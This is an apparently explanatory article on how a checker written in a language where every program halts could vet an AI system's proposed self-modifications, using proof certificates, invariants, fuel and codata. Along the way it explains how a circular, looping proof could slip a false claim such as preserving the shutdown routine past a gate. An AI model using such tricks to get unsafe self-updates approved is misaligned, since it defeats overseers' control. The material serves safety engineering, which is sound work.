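# Checking an AI system's self-modifications in a language where every program halts

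## What is a strongly normalizing language, and what would the checker do?

Some AI systems can write new code for themselves, such as a changed prompt, a patched tool or, in the extreme case, a replacement for the program that makes their decisions. One way to control this is to have a second program, the checker, read each proposed change before it is installed. If the checker accepts the change, the new code takes over; otherwise the old code keeps running. Engineers could write the checker in any programming language, but nearly all the common ones allow programs that run forever. In a strongly normalizing language, every program finishes, whatever order a machine carries out its steps in, so the language cannot express every function that a computer can compute. Whether a checker written in such a language could do its job, and what engineers would gain from using one, depends on some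 old results in logic and on the design of programming languages.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model the running agent as a program p and the proposed update as another program q. A gate V takes the pair and must halt with an answer, 1 for approval or 0 for rejection. In current practice the gate may be a suite of regression tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a network that scores outputs). Moser and colleagues define an improvement as an update with a higher score on some measure J, which may be a measure that no program can compute. They call a gate sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves every real improvement. For any other property required of an update, a sound checker likewise accepts only changes that have the property, and a complete checker accepts every change that has it.

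The gate's work is much easier if the proposer supplies a certificate, a finite proof that the change has the stated property, along with the new code. Without one, the gate has only q's code, and judging that can require reasoning about everything q might ever do. Checking a proof is mechanical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine can always decide whether a finite sequence of formulas is a proof in a formal system, because it can recognize the axioms and each correct use of a rule. The proposer has the harder job of finding the proof, and if nobody finds one, the gate rejects the change even if the change is safe.

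Suppose a system proposes a faster sorting routine for itself, and no update may change what a routine returns. The checker takes the new code and writes the theorem that must hold, which is that for every list, the new routine halts and returns the same list as the old one. It then confirms that each line of the certificate is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If every line passes and the final line matches the theorem, the checker accepts the update. It never runs the new routine on a list. The checker has to write the theorem itself because a proposer that could choose the theorem might submit a valid proof of something irrelevant.

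This example involves three languages, and most confusion on the subject comes from merging them. Engineers write the checker in the host language. The logic of the certificates is the set of axioms and rules that a proof may use, including the axioms that describe how the new code behaves when it runs. The object program, here the sorting routine, may be in yet another language, such as Python or machine code. If the checker loops forever, it never returns an answer. If the sorting routine loops forever, the updated system hangs, but the certificate in this example rules that out. In some logics, proofs are themselves programs, and a proof that loops forever can make a false statement pass as proved, which is worse than either of the other failures.

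A checker written in a language where every program halts can still approve programs that may run forever, because the halting requirement applies to the checker and not to the programs it checks. For example, CompCert is a C compiler that its developers verified in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant with a built-in language in which every program must terminate. The C programs that CompCert translates may run forever.

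### Evaluation, normal forms and termination

The computer scientist David Turner opened his argument for languages without endless programs, Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, with the factorial function:

```
fac 0     = 1
fac (n+1) = (n+1) * fac n
```

A type is a label for the kind of value an expression produces. The type of `fac` is `nat -> nat`, which means it takes a natural number and returns one. A type-checker checks these labels before the program runs and rejects an expression such as `fac fac`, whose argument has the wrong type. Evaluation replaces the left side of an equation with its right side, so `fac 2` becomes `2 * fac 1`, then `2 * (1 * fac 0)`, then `2 * (1 * 1)`, and finally `2`. An expression like `2`, to which no further step applies, is called a normal form.

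Often a machine has a choice of which part to evaluate next, and the choice can matter:

```
first x y = x
loop      = loop
```

Both lines are legal in Haskell, a widely used functional language. Evaluating `first 0 loop` gives `0` if the machine applies the equation for `first` immediately, but never ends if it evaluates the arguments beforehand. An expression is weakly normalizing if, as here, at least one sequence of steps ends. Strong normalization means that every sequence ends. *Strong Normalization for the Calculus of Constructions* (Casinghino, 2010) defines it to mean that no infinite sequence of steps begins at a well-typed expression. Turner adds that the final result is also unique in the languages he has in mind, so implementers can choose the order of evaluation purely for speed or memory.

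Totality is a slightly different property. In a total language every program returns a result on every input, which excludes crashes as well as loops. The usual function for taking the first element of a list fails on the empty list, and Turner suggests giving it an extra argument to fall back on:

```
head d []      = d
head d (x : r) = x
```

Turner also sets 0/0 equal to 0. Strongly normalizing languages are the main kind of total language, but the two properties can differ when a language allows infinite data. The definition `ones = 1 <> ones` describes an endless list of ones, which a machine could unfold forever. Turner classes such lists as codata, which a program produces piece by piece, each in finite time. To preserve normalization, he counts an expression as finished once its first piece has been produced.

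A Turing-complete language can express every computable function. To do so it must allow open-ended search:

```
search p n = if p n then n
             else search p (n+1)
```

This program returns the first number from n upward that has the property p, and it runs forever if there is none. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program halts, and no general method can solve it. Wadler (2015) notes in *Propositions as Types* that a typed language without general recursion has a trivial halting problem, since every program halts, but cannot define some computable functions. Adding general recursion lets the language define every computable function but makes the halting problem unsolvable.

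### The restrictions that secure termination

A language designer guarantees termination by removing the ways to write an endless loop, the most obvious of which is recursion. Turner's rule is that a function may call itself only on a component of its input. Factorial obeys the rule because n is a component of n+1, and so does a function that sums the numbers in a tree by calling itself on the two subtrees. The `search` program breaks the rule because its argument grows.

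A compiler enforces the rule by checking the form of the text, so it also rejects some programs that halt. For example, the standard fast method for raising x to the power n calls itself on n/2, which is smaller than n but is not a component of n when the language builds numbers by adding one at a time. Turner rewrites the method to work through the binary digits of n, and the compiler then accepts it. Coq also tests recursive definitions against a small set of conservative textual criteria, according to *General Recursion*, a chapter of Chlipala's textbook on Coq.

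Loops are possible without any function that calls itself by name:

```
self x = x x
self self
```

The second line evaluates to itself. Types prevent this loop. For `x x` to make sense, x must be a function from some type A to some type B, and since x is also its own argument, it must have type A. Then A would have to equal A → B, but no finite type contains itself as a part. Alonzo Church first devised the lambda calculus, the notation for functions that these languages are based on, as a system of logic. His students Kleene and Rosser found it inconsistent, and Church then added types to rule out self-application. Wadler points out that self-application produces paradox in a logic and endless computation in a programming language.

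Data types offer a third route. Turner bans definitions in which a type appears to the left of an arrow in its own description, and gives an example that he names `silly`. A short function shows the damage it could do:

```
data silly = Silly (silly -> nat)
run (Silly f) = f (Silly f)
```

Neither line contains a recursive call, yet `run (Silly run)` evaluates to itself and so never halts. The type allows self-application again, because `run` can take a wrapped copy of itself as its argument. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) sets a more general version as an exercise. If some type t equals t → b, then a well-known term Y, for which Y f evaluates to f (Y f), has a type. A programmer can then use Y to write unrestricted recursion again.

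Each restriction is necessary, but a separate proof is needed that together they are enough to make every program halt. Amadio gives two arguments for the simplest typed language. In the first, he assigns every type a degree, which rises with the nesting of its arrows, and always evaluates an innermost function call of the highest degree. Each step then lowers the highest degree in the program or leaves fewer calls at that degree, which cannot continue forever. This argument covers only one order of evaluation. To cover every order, he interprets each type as a set of terms that halt however they are evaluated. A term belongs to the set for A → B if it turns each member of the set for A into a member of the set for B. Induction over the typing rules then shows that every well-typed term belongs to the set for its type.

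Strong normalization is much harder to prove for richer languages. Casinghino reports that the original proof for the calculus of constructions, the core of Coq, contained at least two errors, which later authors avoided by using different, correct proofs. The theorem is about a language as defined on paper, so its users depend on the proof being correct and on the software matching the definition.

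The languages in this family differ mainly in what their types can express.

- System T, due to Kurt Gödel, has numbers, functions that take other functions as arguments, and recursion that counts down.
- System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds discovered independently, adds functions that take types as arguments, so that one sorting function serves lists of anything. It also admits some harmless forms of self-application.
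- Dependent type theory lets types mention values, as in "list of length n". The calculus of constructions belongs here, and Coq and Agda, another proof assistant, both build on extensions of it.

Strong normalization has a second use in a language with dependent types. A list of length 2+2 has to count as a list of length 4, so the type-checker must recognize when two terms evaluate to the same result, a relation called conversion. If all evaluation ends, the type-checker can evaluate both terms to their normal forms and compare them, which is why type-checking is decidable, as Casinghino notes. If some terms ran forever, the type-checker would be "running smack into the halting problem," in the words of *Library Cpdt.Coinductive*, another chapter of the Coq textbook.

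### Proofs as programs

In 1934 the logician Haskell Curry noticed that the type of a function, A → B, can also be read as the statement "A implies B", and that whenever a function of that type exists, the statement is provable. William Howard extended the match to the rest of logic in 1969. In Wadler's summary, propositions correspond to types, proofs to programs, and the simplification of a proof to the evaluation of a program. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A or B" is one of the two, marked to show which. A proof that A implies B is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So this small program

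```
swap : A & B -> B & A
swap (a, b) = (b, a)
```

is a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". Dependent types supply "for all" and "there exists", and with those a type can state that a sorting routine returns a sorted list for every input. A certificate can then be a program, and to check it is to check its type.

With unrestricted recursion this scheme collapses. *Library Cpdt.Coinductive* gives a one-line example, here in the notation of the earlier programs:

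```
bad : unit -> P
bad u = bad u
```

The type `unit` has only one value, so it carries no information. P can be any statement, such as "0 equals 1" or "this update leaves the shutdown routine intact". The type-checker confirms that `bad` returns a proof of P if the call to `bad` on the right returns one, and the first line declares that it does. The argument is circular, but the type-checker accepts it because the types match.

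A type-checker doesn't need to run a program to check its type, so it would halt promptly on `bad` and accept it. A looping certificate does harm because the checker wrongly accepts it, and a time limit on the checker would not prevent that.

Strong normalization solves this problem. A contradiction corresponds to a type with no values. If a program had that type and rested on no extra assumptions, its evaluation would have to end, and in these languages it would end in a value of that type. Since there is no such value, the program cannot exist, and the logic is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. Gerhard Gentzen found an argument of this form for logic in 1935. In Wadler's account of it, a fully simplified proof contains only parts of the statement it proves, and falsehood has no parts, so falsehood cannot be proved.

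The logic must at least be consistent, because an inconsistent one can prove every statement, including that every update is safe. But even a consistent logic can yield valid proofs of false claims about the actual machine if its axioms misdescribe how the object program runs. Certificates also do not have to be programs. A checker can read proofs in ordinary set theory, which are lists of formulas and cannot loop, but then trust in the logic needs a justification other than normalization.

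### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Anyone who relies on a logic would like a proof that it is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, one cannot prove a consistent formal system's consistency within the system itself if a machine can recognize its axioms and one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic in it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "certain amount" of arithmetic needed for the standard proofs is roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, which covers functions defined by simple counting-down recursion. The arithmetic of addition alone is too weak for the theorem to apply, but any logic in which one could verify interesting software is well above the threshold. The theorem does not rule out proving a system's consistency in a different system, and mathematicians have good proofs of this kind for many systems. A system's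 proof of its own consistency would provide little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

Of the three languages in the set-up, the theorem concerns the logic of the certificates. A checker can still read its own source code as data and verify many facts about it. For a dependent type theory, strong normalization implies consistency. By the theorem, a consistent theory that can prove this implication therefore cannot prove its own strong normalization. Its users must take the guarantee from a stronger theory or assume it.

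### Where the question arose

The idea of allowing only proved changes goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its evaluator as a checker that always halts, accepting if the record it is given contains a valid proof of the required theorem and rejecting otherwise.

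In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, studied agents that must justify their rewrites by formal proof. In their model, simple approaches either let the agent put off an important task forever or leave it unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites. They call the second failure the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This obstacle is different from the simpler problem that some safe changes have no proof. In the forum exchange *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposed requiring a proof of safety for every modification, and accepted losing the changes that are safe but not provably safe. The reply was that MIRI's work had started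 from this "obvious" strategy and that the difficulty was a different one.

In the short, unfinished draft *Strongly-normalising agents*, Bak (2015) responded to that line of work with agents built on a dependently typed language L that has no general recursion. Type-checking for L is decidable, the corresponding logic is consistent, and an agent accepts a proposition when it has a term of L that proves that proposition. The program that controls the agent is also a term of L, so the design would require both a checker that always halts and agent code that does without open-ended search.

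## Can a language in which every program halts check programs that may not?

Yes, because the checker never has to run the code it is checking. It treats that code as data and checks a certificate, which is a proof about what the code would do at each step. An endless loop has a finite text, and a finite proof can cover everything the loop will ever do.

### Programs as data

Every Coq function halts on every input, but Forster (2014), in *A Formal and Constructive Theory of Computation*, used Coq to define and study a small Turing-complete language called L. Coq represents a program of L as a tree whose nodes are variables, function definitions and function calls. The program `self self`, which never halts, is a tree of nine nodes. A Coq function can copy this tree or search it for undefined variables without running the program, so the function always halts.

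Forster describes how programs of L run with a relation between trees that holds between s and t when s turns into t in one step. No total function could return the final result of every program of L, since some programs have none. The relation avoids this problem because it only specifies which single steps are legal. The only legal step from `self self` leads back to `self self`, so a short induction in Coq proves that this program never reaches a result, even though every program in Coq itself halts.

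The same method works for programs that exchange messages with the outside world. Each step then relates two states, which are the contents of the program's memory at one moment and at the next. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) describes each machine in a distributed system by which states it may start in and which pairs of old and new states count as a legal step. The code on each machine is a loop that begins `while (true)`.

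### An agent's budget loop

Overspending is a practical problem for AI agents. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets across 21 software frameworks. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

Suppose an agent serves requests forever and has a budget b of 100 units. Each request brings an amount r to spend and n pages of text to process. The present code pays out one unit at a time and checks before each unit that the budget is not empty. The agent proposes a faster loop that makes a single payment:

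```
b := 100
forever:
    receive r and n
    b := b - min(b, r)
    while n > 0:
        process one page
        n := n - 1
    reply
```

The new loop spends r if the budget covers it, and otherwise spends whatever is left. It must keep 0 ≤ b ≤ 100 at all times. Testing cannot establish this, because a test covers only finitely many requests and the requests never end.

A state of this loop consists of a mode (idle or busy), the budget b and the number n of pages left. The loop starts at (idle, 100, 0), and three rules describe its steps:

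```
receive : (idle, b, 0)   -> (busy, b - min(b, r), n)
                            for any r >= 0 and n >= 0
work    : (busy, b, n+1) -> (busy, b, n)
reply   : (busy, b, 0)   -> (idle, b, 0)
```

The checker must derive these rules from the program text, since a proposer who supplied them could describe a different loop. The `receive` rule relates one idle state to infinitely many busy ones, one for each r and n that might arrive. A proof about the relation therefore covers every possible sequence of requests.

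The proof needs an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here the required property can serve as its own invariant, and the certificate has to prove four things:

- Start: 0 ≤ 100 ≤ 100.
- Receive: if 0 ≤ b ≤ 100 and r ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ b − min(b, r) ≤ 100.
- Work: if 0 ≤ b ≤ 100 before the step, the same holds after it.
- Reply: if 0 ≤ b ≤ 100 before the step, the same holds after it.

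The last two are immediate because those steps do not change b. For `receive`, min(b, r) is at most b, so subtracting it cannot take b below zero. It is also at least zero, because b and r both are, so subtracting it cannot raise b. One use of mathematical induction completes the proof. If the statement holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds after k steps, for every k.

In full, this proof takes perhaps a few dozen lines. The checker's running time depends on the length of the certificate, not on how long the loop will run. Its recursion also satisfies Turner's rule, because the lines still to be checked are a component of the whole list. Hawblitzel and colleagues use the same simplification in their much larger proofs, where proving a property like this one requires reasoning about only two states at a time.

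The obligations also expose mistakes. If the code let r be negative, a request for −50 units at b = 100 would raise the budget to 150, so the `receive` line would have no valid proof.

A mistake in the property itself is harder to catch. Suppose the old loop had already spent 60 units when the new one took over. The new loop sets b to 100 again, so the agent could spend a total of 160 units while b never left its range. To rule this out, the engineers could add a variable t for the total spent, require t ≤ 100, and make the new loop start from the old loop's t and b. The statement "t + b = 100 and b ≥ 0" is then an invariant that implies t ≤ 100. The requirement t ≤ 100 is not an invariant by itself, because a step from t = 100 and b = 50 could break it. Proofs about loops often need a stronger statement than the property being proved, and finding that statement is usually the hard part.

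AI models can now do some of that work. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes how the model Opus 5.5 proved a theorem about a loop written in Rust. It found the invariant without seeing an existing proof, and took about two minutes to write about 150 lines for Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. The model could fill in only the proof and had to keep the theorem's statement identical, byte for byte.

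### Certificates in working systems

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) includes a real certificate that depends on similar arithmetic. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, once a built-in verifier has confirmed that they are safe. In the example, a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, and the second starts where the first ends and takes up at most 800 − u, so it cannot run past byte 800. But the verifier tracks u and 800 − u separately, recording only that each lies between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1600 and rejects the program.

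The certificate assumes that the write passes byte 800 and derives a contradiction in 33 steps, which fit into 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The decisive step proves that u + (800 − u) = 800, the relation between the two numbers that the verifier had lost.

Programs loaded this way must terminate, so the example shows how small a certificate can be, but not how to handle an endless loop. Keel's checker, however, is an example of code as data. Cai and colleagues first wrote it as a functional program in Lean and proved it sound. They then wrote a version in a fragment of C, represented in Lean as a tree, and proved that this version agrees with the first and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. They also found 13 bugs in the unverified checker that Keel replaces, some of which would let an unsafe program with a forged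 certificate into the kernel.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime written in Lean that is the closest counterpart to the budget loop for agents. Its event loop wakes agents, calls models and starts tools, and an agent can start other agents and lend them part of its budget. By one theorem about the code, a whole family of agents can spend no more in total than the budget of the agent at its root. The theorem covers one batch of loans, and later loans and repayments would need a further invariant.

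Any proof of this kind is about a variable in a program, whose value can differ from the amount billed. Khan built a budget mechanism that reserves an estimated cost before each call to a model and refuses the call if the reservation would exceed the cap. The mechanism limits only the spending that the model's provider reports. If the provider reports the wrong amount, or charges for hidden reasoning that the estimate did not allow for, the agent can exceed its real budget while b stays in range.

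### Answering every request

A loop that did nothing would also keep b between 0 and 100. The engineers presumably also want every request to receive a reply after finitely many steps. Hawblitzel and colleagues call the budget property a safety property, because it rules out wrong actions, and the reply property a liveness property, because it requires a useful action to happen eventually.

An invariant cannot establish liveness alone, but a decreasing measure can. Define the measure of a state as n + 1 when the loop is busy and 0 when it is idle. The certificate then has to prove two things:

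- In every busy state some rule applies. If n > 0 it is `work`, and if n = 0 it is `reply`.
- Every step from a busy state lowers the measure. A `work` step takes it from n + 2 to n + 1, and a `reply` step takes it from 1 to 0.

A natural number cannot decrease forever, so every request must eventually receive a reply. A request with three pages starts at measure 4 and receives its reply after exactly four steps. The loop still runs forever, because each new request raises the measure again.

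Agents that retry failed work need a more careful measure. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study workflows in which each task has a limited number of attempts, but a late failure can send an earlier task back to be redone with its attempts restored. The number of remaining attempts then rises, so it cannot serve as the measure. They instead use a pair of numbers, the repairs still allowed and the attempts still allowed, and compare attempts only when the repairs are equal. Each repair lowers the first number, so the pair decreases even if the second number rises.

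For this to work, the limit on repairs must apply to the whole workflow. If each task had its own limit, two tasks could keep repairing each other forever. With a global limit of R repairs, the worst-case number of attempts is R + 1 times the sum of the attempts allowed for each task. Two tasks with three and two attempts and a limit of four repairs can make at most (4 + 1) × (3 + 2) = 25 attempts, and an operator can calculate this before starting the run. A certificate can bound resource use in general in a similar way. *CrossCheck I* (2026) presents a checker for such bounds. The checker's core is proved sound in Lean, but the parser that reads the certificates from a file is unverified.

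The reply property depends on assumptions that the budget property does not. The `work` rule treats "process one page" as a single step that finishes. If processing a page means calling an outside service that never responds, the agent hangs and the proof does not apply to it. Hawblitzel and colleagues state such assumptions explicitly. For one of their two systems, they assume that each machine's main loop keeps running and that the network eventually delivers any message sent repeatedly.

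They found liveness much harder to prove than safety because it concerns infinite sequences of states. But most of their liveness proofs reduce to a chain of small steps of the form "if A holds, then B eventually holds". To prove a step, they show that A persists until B holds, that a certain action taken while A holds brings about B, and that the program keeps repeating this action. The first two conditions again involve only pairs of neighboring states. The third follows from how the loop schedules its actions. If a loop runs 100 times a second and takes five actions in turn, each action occurs 20 times a second, so B holds at most a twentieth of a second after A does.

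### Interpreters with fuel

Proofs about steps do not run the object program, but engineers sometimes want to run it inside the total language, for instance to test it. *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* (McBride, 2015) shows how to describe any Turing machine in Agda, a total language. The description gives only the machine's next move. If the machine is in a halting state, the description returns that state; otherwise it requests another call on the next state. It does not specify how those requests will be carried out, or for how long.

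One way to carry them out is to supply fuel, a number that limits the steps:

```
run 0     s = timeout s
run (n+1) s = if final s then done s
              else run n (next s)
```

Here `next` performs one step of the object program, with the incoming requests fixed in advance. Since n is a component of n+1, the definition satisfies Turner's rule, and `run` halts whether or not the object program would. If the program finishes within the limit, `run` returns its result. McBride calls this the petrol-driven method and notes that adding fuel, which means raising the limit, never loses a result. Forster proves the same for his interpreter of L. He also proves that the interpreter agrees with the step relation, so a program has a result exactly when some amount of fuel is enough to reach it.

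A program that never finishes times out on every run. A single time-out doesn't show that a program never finishes, because it might have finished one step later, but a proof can cover all amounts of fuel at once. Kumar and Myreen (2018) state in *Clocked Definitions in HOL* that a program runs forever exactly when it times out for every initial amount of fuel. Safety properties can also be stated this way. According to *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025), a typical theorem is that for any amount of fuel, a well-typed program either produces a value of the right type or times out. This covers every finite stretch of an endless run. For the budget loop, the theorem would be that the state `run` returns satisfies 0 ≤ b ≤ 100 for every n. The `timeout` above carries the state because an interpreter that returned only the word "timeout" would discard b.

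Fuel also complicates proofs. Adding an instruction that does nothing should not change what a program means, but if every instruction uses fuel, the longer version can time out where the shorter one finishes. Any theorem that the two are equal then needs extra conditions about fuel. Kumar and Myreen address this by using fuel only when a `while` loop repeats. In their small language, every other recursive call is on a smaller piece of the program, so it would end anyway. They used their methods to define the 13 intermediate languages of the CakeML compiler.

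If a programmer can calculate in advance how many steps an algorithm needs, that much fuel will always let it finish. Turner calls this a "sledge-hammer" for rewriting such algorithms in a total language. Keel's C checker similarly sets two counters, for time and memory, in proportion to the size of its input.

### Codata and the operating system

No amount of fuel is enough for a program that is meant to run indefinitely. Turner raised the obvious objection to his own proposal: if all programs terminate, how would anyone write an operating system? His answer was codata. An operating system can be a function from an endless stream of requests to an endless stream of responses. The payments of the budget loop look like this in his notation:

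```
serve b (r <> rs) =
    min b r <> serve (b - min b r) rs
```

The symbol `<>` attaches one item to the front of a stream. Given a budget of 100 and requests for 30, 50, 40 and 10 units, `serve` outputs 30, 50, 20 and 0, then zeros for as long as requests arrive. The definition calls itself on an argument that never gets smaller, so Turner's rule for ordinary recursion would forbid it. His separate rule for codata allows the recursive call because it comes after a `<>`, which means the program must produce an item before it continues.

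McBride replies that an operating system has to stay responsive, which is different from never stopping. A program stuck in a silent loop never stops, but it is useless. In his codata version of a computation, each piece is either a final answer or a pause, where the program's environment can either continue the computation or stop it. Such a program may run forever, but it must always reach the next pause, so a user can always interrupt it.

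A program that can always be paused may still never answer. *Interaction Trees* (Xia, Zakowski and colleagues, 2019) presents a Coq library in which a program is a tree of codata with three kinds of node: a final result, a silent internal step, or a visible event followed by one branch for each possible response. One example repeatedly reads a number and prints it, forever. Another, called `spin`, consists only of silent steps. Coq accepts both because a finite amount of computation always reveals the next node. A user could interrupt `spin` but would never see an event or a result. `serve` avoids this problem because its type has no silent steps. An agent whose type allows them needs a proof like the one with the decreasing measure.

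Programs written as codata can be run without choosing a limit on the number of steps in advance. Xia and colleagues translate theirs into ordinary executable code and connect them to libraries outside Coq. But the software that runs such a program needs an endless loop, outside the total language, to repeatedly evaluate the next piece. This loop can be very short. In IronFleet, the corresponding loop is a few lines that people must read and trust.

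Using codata mainly burdens the people who write the proofs. Coq enforces its rule for codata by checking the form of the text, which Xia and colleagues find awkward for large systems assembled from parts. Coq also has limited support for proofs about codata. Their library hides most of these difficulties from its users. Wadler (2018), in *Progress + Preservation = Evaluation*, considered codata for a textbook's evaluator but chose a step count, which was simpler and did not require him to explain proofs about infinite objects.

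A proof about the step relation gives a stronger guarantee than fuel or codata because it covers all inputs and all time without running anything. But because nothing runs, it offers no way to test whether the relation describes the real program, and Xia and colleagues criticize specifications that are only relations for this reason. Engineers can combine the methods by testing an interpreter against the real program, proving that the interpreter agrees with the relation, and letting certificates refer to the relation alone.

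McBride concludes that partial and total languages differ only in what one can guarantee, not in what one can do with them. A function from requests to answers guarantees an answer, one from requests to a fuel-limited result guarantees an answer or a time-out, and one from requests to codata guarantees that it will keep reaching the next pause. This distinction is useful for a checker because its own type can guarantee a verdict on every input, while the types it uses for object programs guarantee less.

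### Deciding whether an arbitrary program halts

No checker in a total language can take an arbitrary program of a Turing-complete language, with no certificate, and always determine correctly whether it halts. But a Turing-complete host language would not help. Forster proves this for L. Suppose that some program u could take the code of any program and decide whether that program halts when given its own code as input. Then one could write

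```
t x = if u x then loop else 0
```

and give t its own code. If u answers that t halts, t loops. If u answers that t does not halt, t returns 0. Either way u is wrong, so u cannot exist. The result carries over to total languages because a Turing-complete language can express every program that a total one can, so a halting decider written in a total language would also provide one in L. By Rice's theorem, the same limit applies to every nontrivial question about what programs compute.

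A checker written in a Turing-complete host language can run the object program and report that it halts if it ever does. This test is one-sided because it returns no result for a program that runs forever. A total language can express the same open-ended test as codata, by trying one unit of fuel, then two, then three, and so on. Neither version can serve as the gate for an update, because the gate must return an answer for every proposal, including the ones that loop forever.

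## Which functions can a total language not express, and does a checker need them?

Every total language leaves out some computable functions that return a result on every input. A proof checker does not need them. If a language is at least as rich as System T, any program for a function it leaves out must run for an extremely long time on some inputs, whereas an engineer can work out in advance the maximum number of steps a proof checker will take.

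### The diagonal argument

In any total language, the programs that turn one natural number into another are finite texts, so we can list them, shortest first, and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let u(x, y) be the result of running program x on input y. Every program halts, so u(x, y) always has a value, and a computer can find it by looking up program x and running it on y.

Suppose the list began with the four programs below. The table gives their results on the inputs 0 to 3, and the last row adds 1 to each number in brackets:

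```
              0     1     2     3
0:  n        [0]    1     2     3
1:  1         1    [1]    1     1
2:  2 * n     0     2    [4]    6
3:  n * n     0     1     4    [9]

d             1     2     5    10
```

The last row is the function d(x) = u(x, x) + 1. It differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on down the list. Suppose someone could write u in the language.

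1. Then d is also a program of the language, since it only calls u and adds one.
2. So d has a number in the list, say k.
3. Running program k on input k gives d(k), so u(k, k) = d(k).
4. But by its definition, d(k) = u(k, k) + 1.
5. Then d(k) = d(k) + 1, which is true of no number.

The language can therefore express neither u, a self-interpreter for these programs, nor d. Both are total functions that a program in a Turing-complete language can compute.

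In a Turing-complete language, d can have a number k, and the same steps give the equation d(k) = d(k) + 1. This is not a contradiction, because running d on k means running d on k again, and so on forever, so d(k) has no value.

*Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* proves the result for every language whose programs all halt, provided that a machine can recognize which texts are programs of the language. Without that condition, there would be no way to compute the list. For example, the set of all C programs that halt on every input includes a program for every total computable function, but no compiler could determine which texts belong to the set. Adding u to the language as a built-in operation would not fix the gap, because the extended language has its own list, and the same argument produces another missing function.

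### What System T and System F contain

The diagonal argument shows that a total language can't express some computable functions, but not whether anyone would want them. Logicians know exactly which functions System T and System F can express. They call a function provably total in a logic if some program for it can be proved, in that logic, to return a result on every input.

System T expresses exactly the functions that are provably total in first-order arithmetic (the usual axioms for natural numbers, with induction). *A refinement of a part of Gödel's theorem on provably total functions* (Thibau, 1995) proves in detail that every System T program from numbers to numbers is provably total. The converse follows from a method Gödel published in 1958 for translating arithmetic into System T. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) describes this method, which takes a proof that for every x there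 is a y with some property and yields a System T program that computes such a y from x.

System F similarly matches second-order arithmetic, in which one can also make statements about all sets of numbers. *MacNeille completion and Buchholz' Omega rule for parameter-free second order logics* (2018) notes that the numerical functions of System F are exactly those that second-order arithmetic can prove total.

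First-order arithmetic can prove that each individual System T program halts, but it cannot prove the single statement that all of them halt. If it could, it could also prove that the missing function u is total, and by these results System T would then contain u.

Wilhelm Ackermann devised a function, A(m, n), that gives an idea of the scale. When m is 0, it returns n + 1. When m is larger, it starts with x = 1 and replaces x with A(m − 1, x) a total of n + 1 times. So A(1, 3) starts with 1 and adds one four times, which gives 5.

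Ackermann's function of m and n equals n + 2 when m = 1, 2n + 3 when m = 2, and 2^(n+3) − 3 when m = 3. When m = 4, it equals 13 for n = 0 and 65,533 for n = 1, and for n = 2 it has 19,729 digits. Each increase of m by one adds one more nested loop to the computation. A primitive recursive function, one built from recursions that count down and return numbers, has a fixed number of nested loops, so for some m Ackermann's function grows faster than it does.

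Students often learn this as proof that counting-down recursion is weak. Turner objects that the result holds only for languages in which functions cannot return other functions. System T has no such limit:

```
repeat f 0     = f 1
repeat f (n+1) = f (repeat f n)

ack 0     = succ
ack (m+1) = repeat (ack m)
```

Here `succ` adds one, and `ack m` is a function that takes n and returns A(m, n). Both recursions reduce their argument by one at each call, so the definitions are legal in System T.

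*Taking a Detour to Zero* (2016) measures System T against the Wainer hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly fast-growing functions in which each level repeatedly applies the function from the level below. Ackermann's function corresponds to the first level after all the finite ones, and System T can express functions at infinitely many levels above that.

System T cannot express the Goodstein function, which returns the number of steps a Goodstein sequence takes to reach zero. To build the sequence that starts from 4, we write 4 as 2^2, replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3^3 − 1 = 26. We then write 26 in powers of 3, as 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2, replace every 3 with 4 and subtract 1, which gives 41. The next number is 60. The numbers keep growing for a very long time, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence eventually reaches zero from any start. It takes five steps from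 3, while from 4 the number of steps has about 121 million digits. System T lacks the function because first-order arithmetic cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. Second-order arithmetic can prove it, so System F can express the function.

Every function missing from System T must be slow to compute in this way. Suppose a function has a program, in any language, that finishes within A(x, x) steps on every input x. A System T program can calculate A(x, x), interpret the original program for up to that many steps, and return the result, so the function is in System T. The same reasoning works with any other System T function as the limit. Every program for a missing function must therefore exceed every such limit on some inputs, and no user would wait for an answer on those inputs.

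A language with only primitive recursive functions shows the same pattern at a lower level. It cannot define one evaluator for all its functions, because the evaluator would grow like Ackermann's function. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, needed to run programs inside such a system. The AI model Claude, which wrote the formal proofs, used a machine that takes one step at a time, and then had to find, for each function f, a second function that calculates enough fuel (the number of steps allowed) to run f on any input. Claude got stuck on this until Coquand suggested a known method. The system has such a fuel function for each f, but no single one that works for every f.

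### Recoding ordinary algorithms

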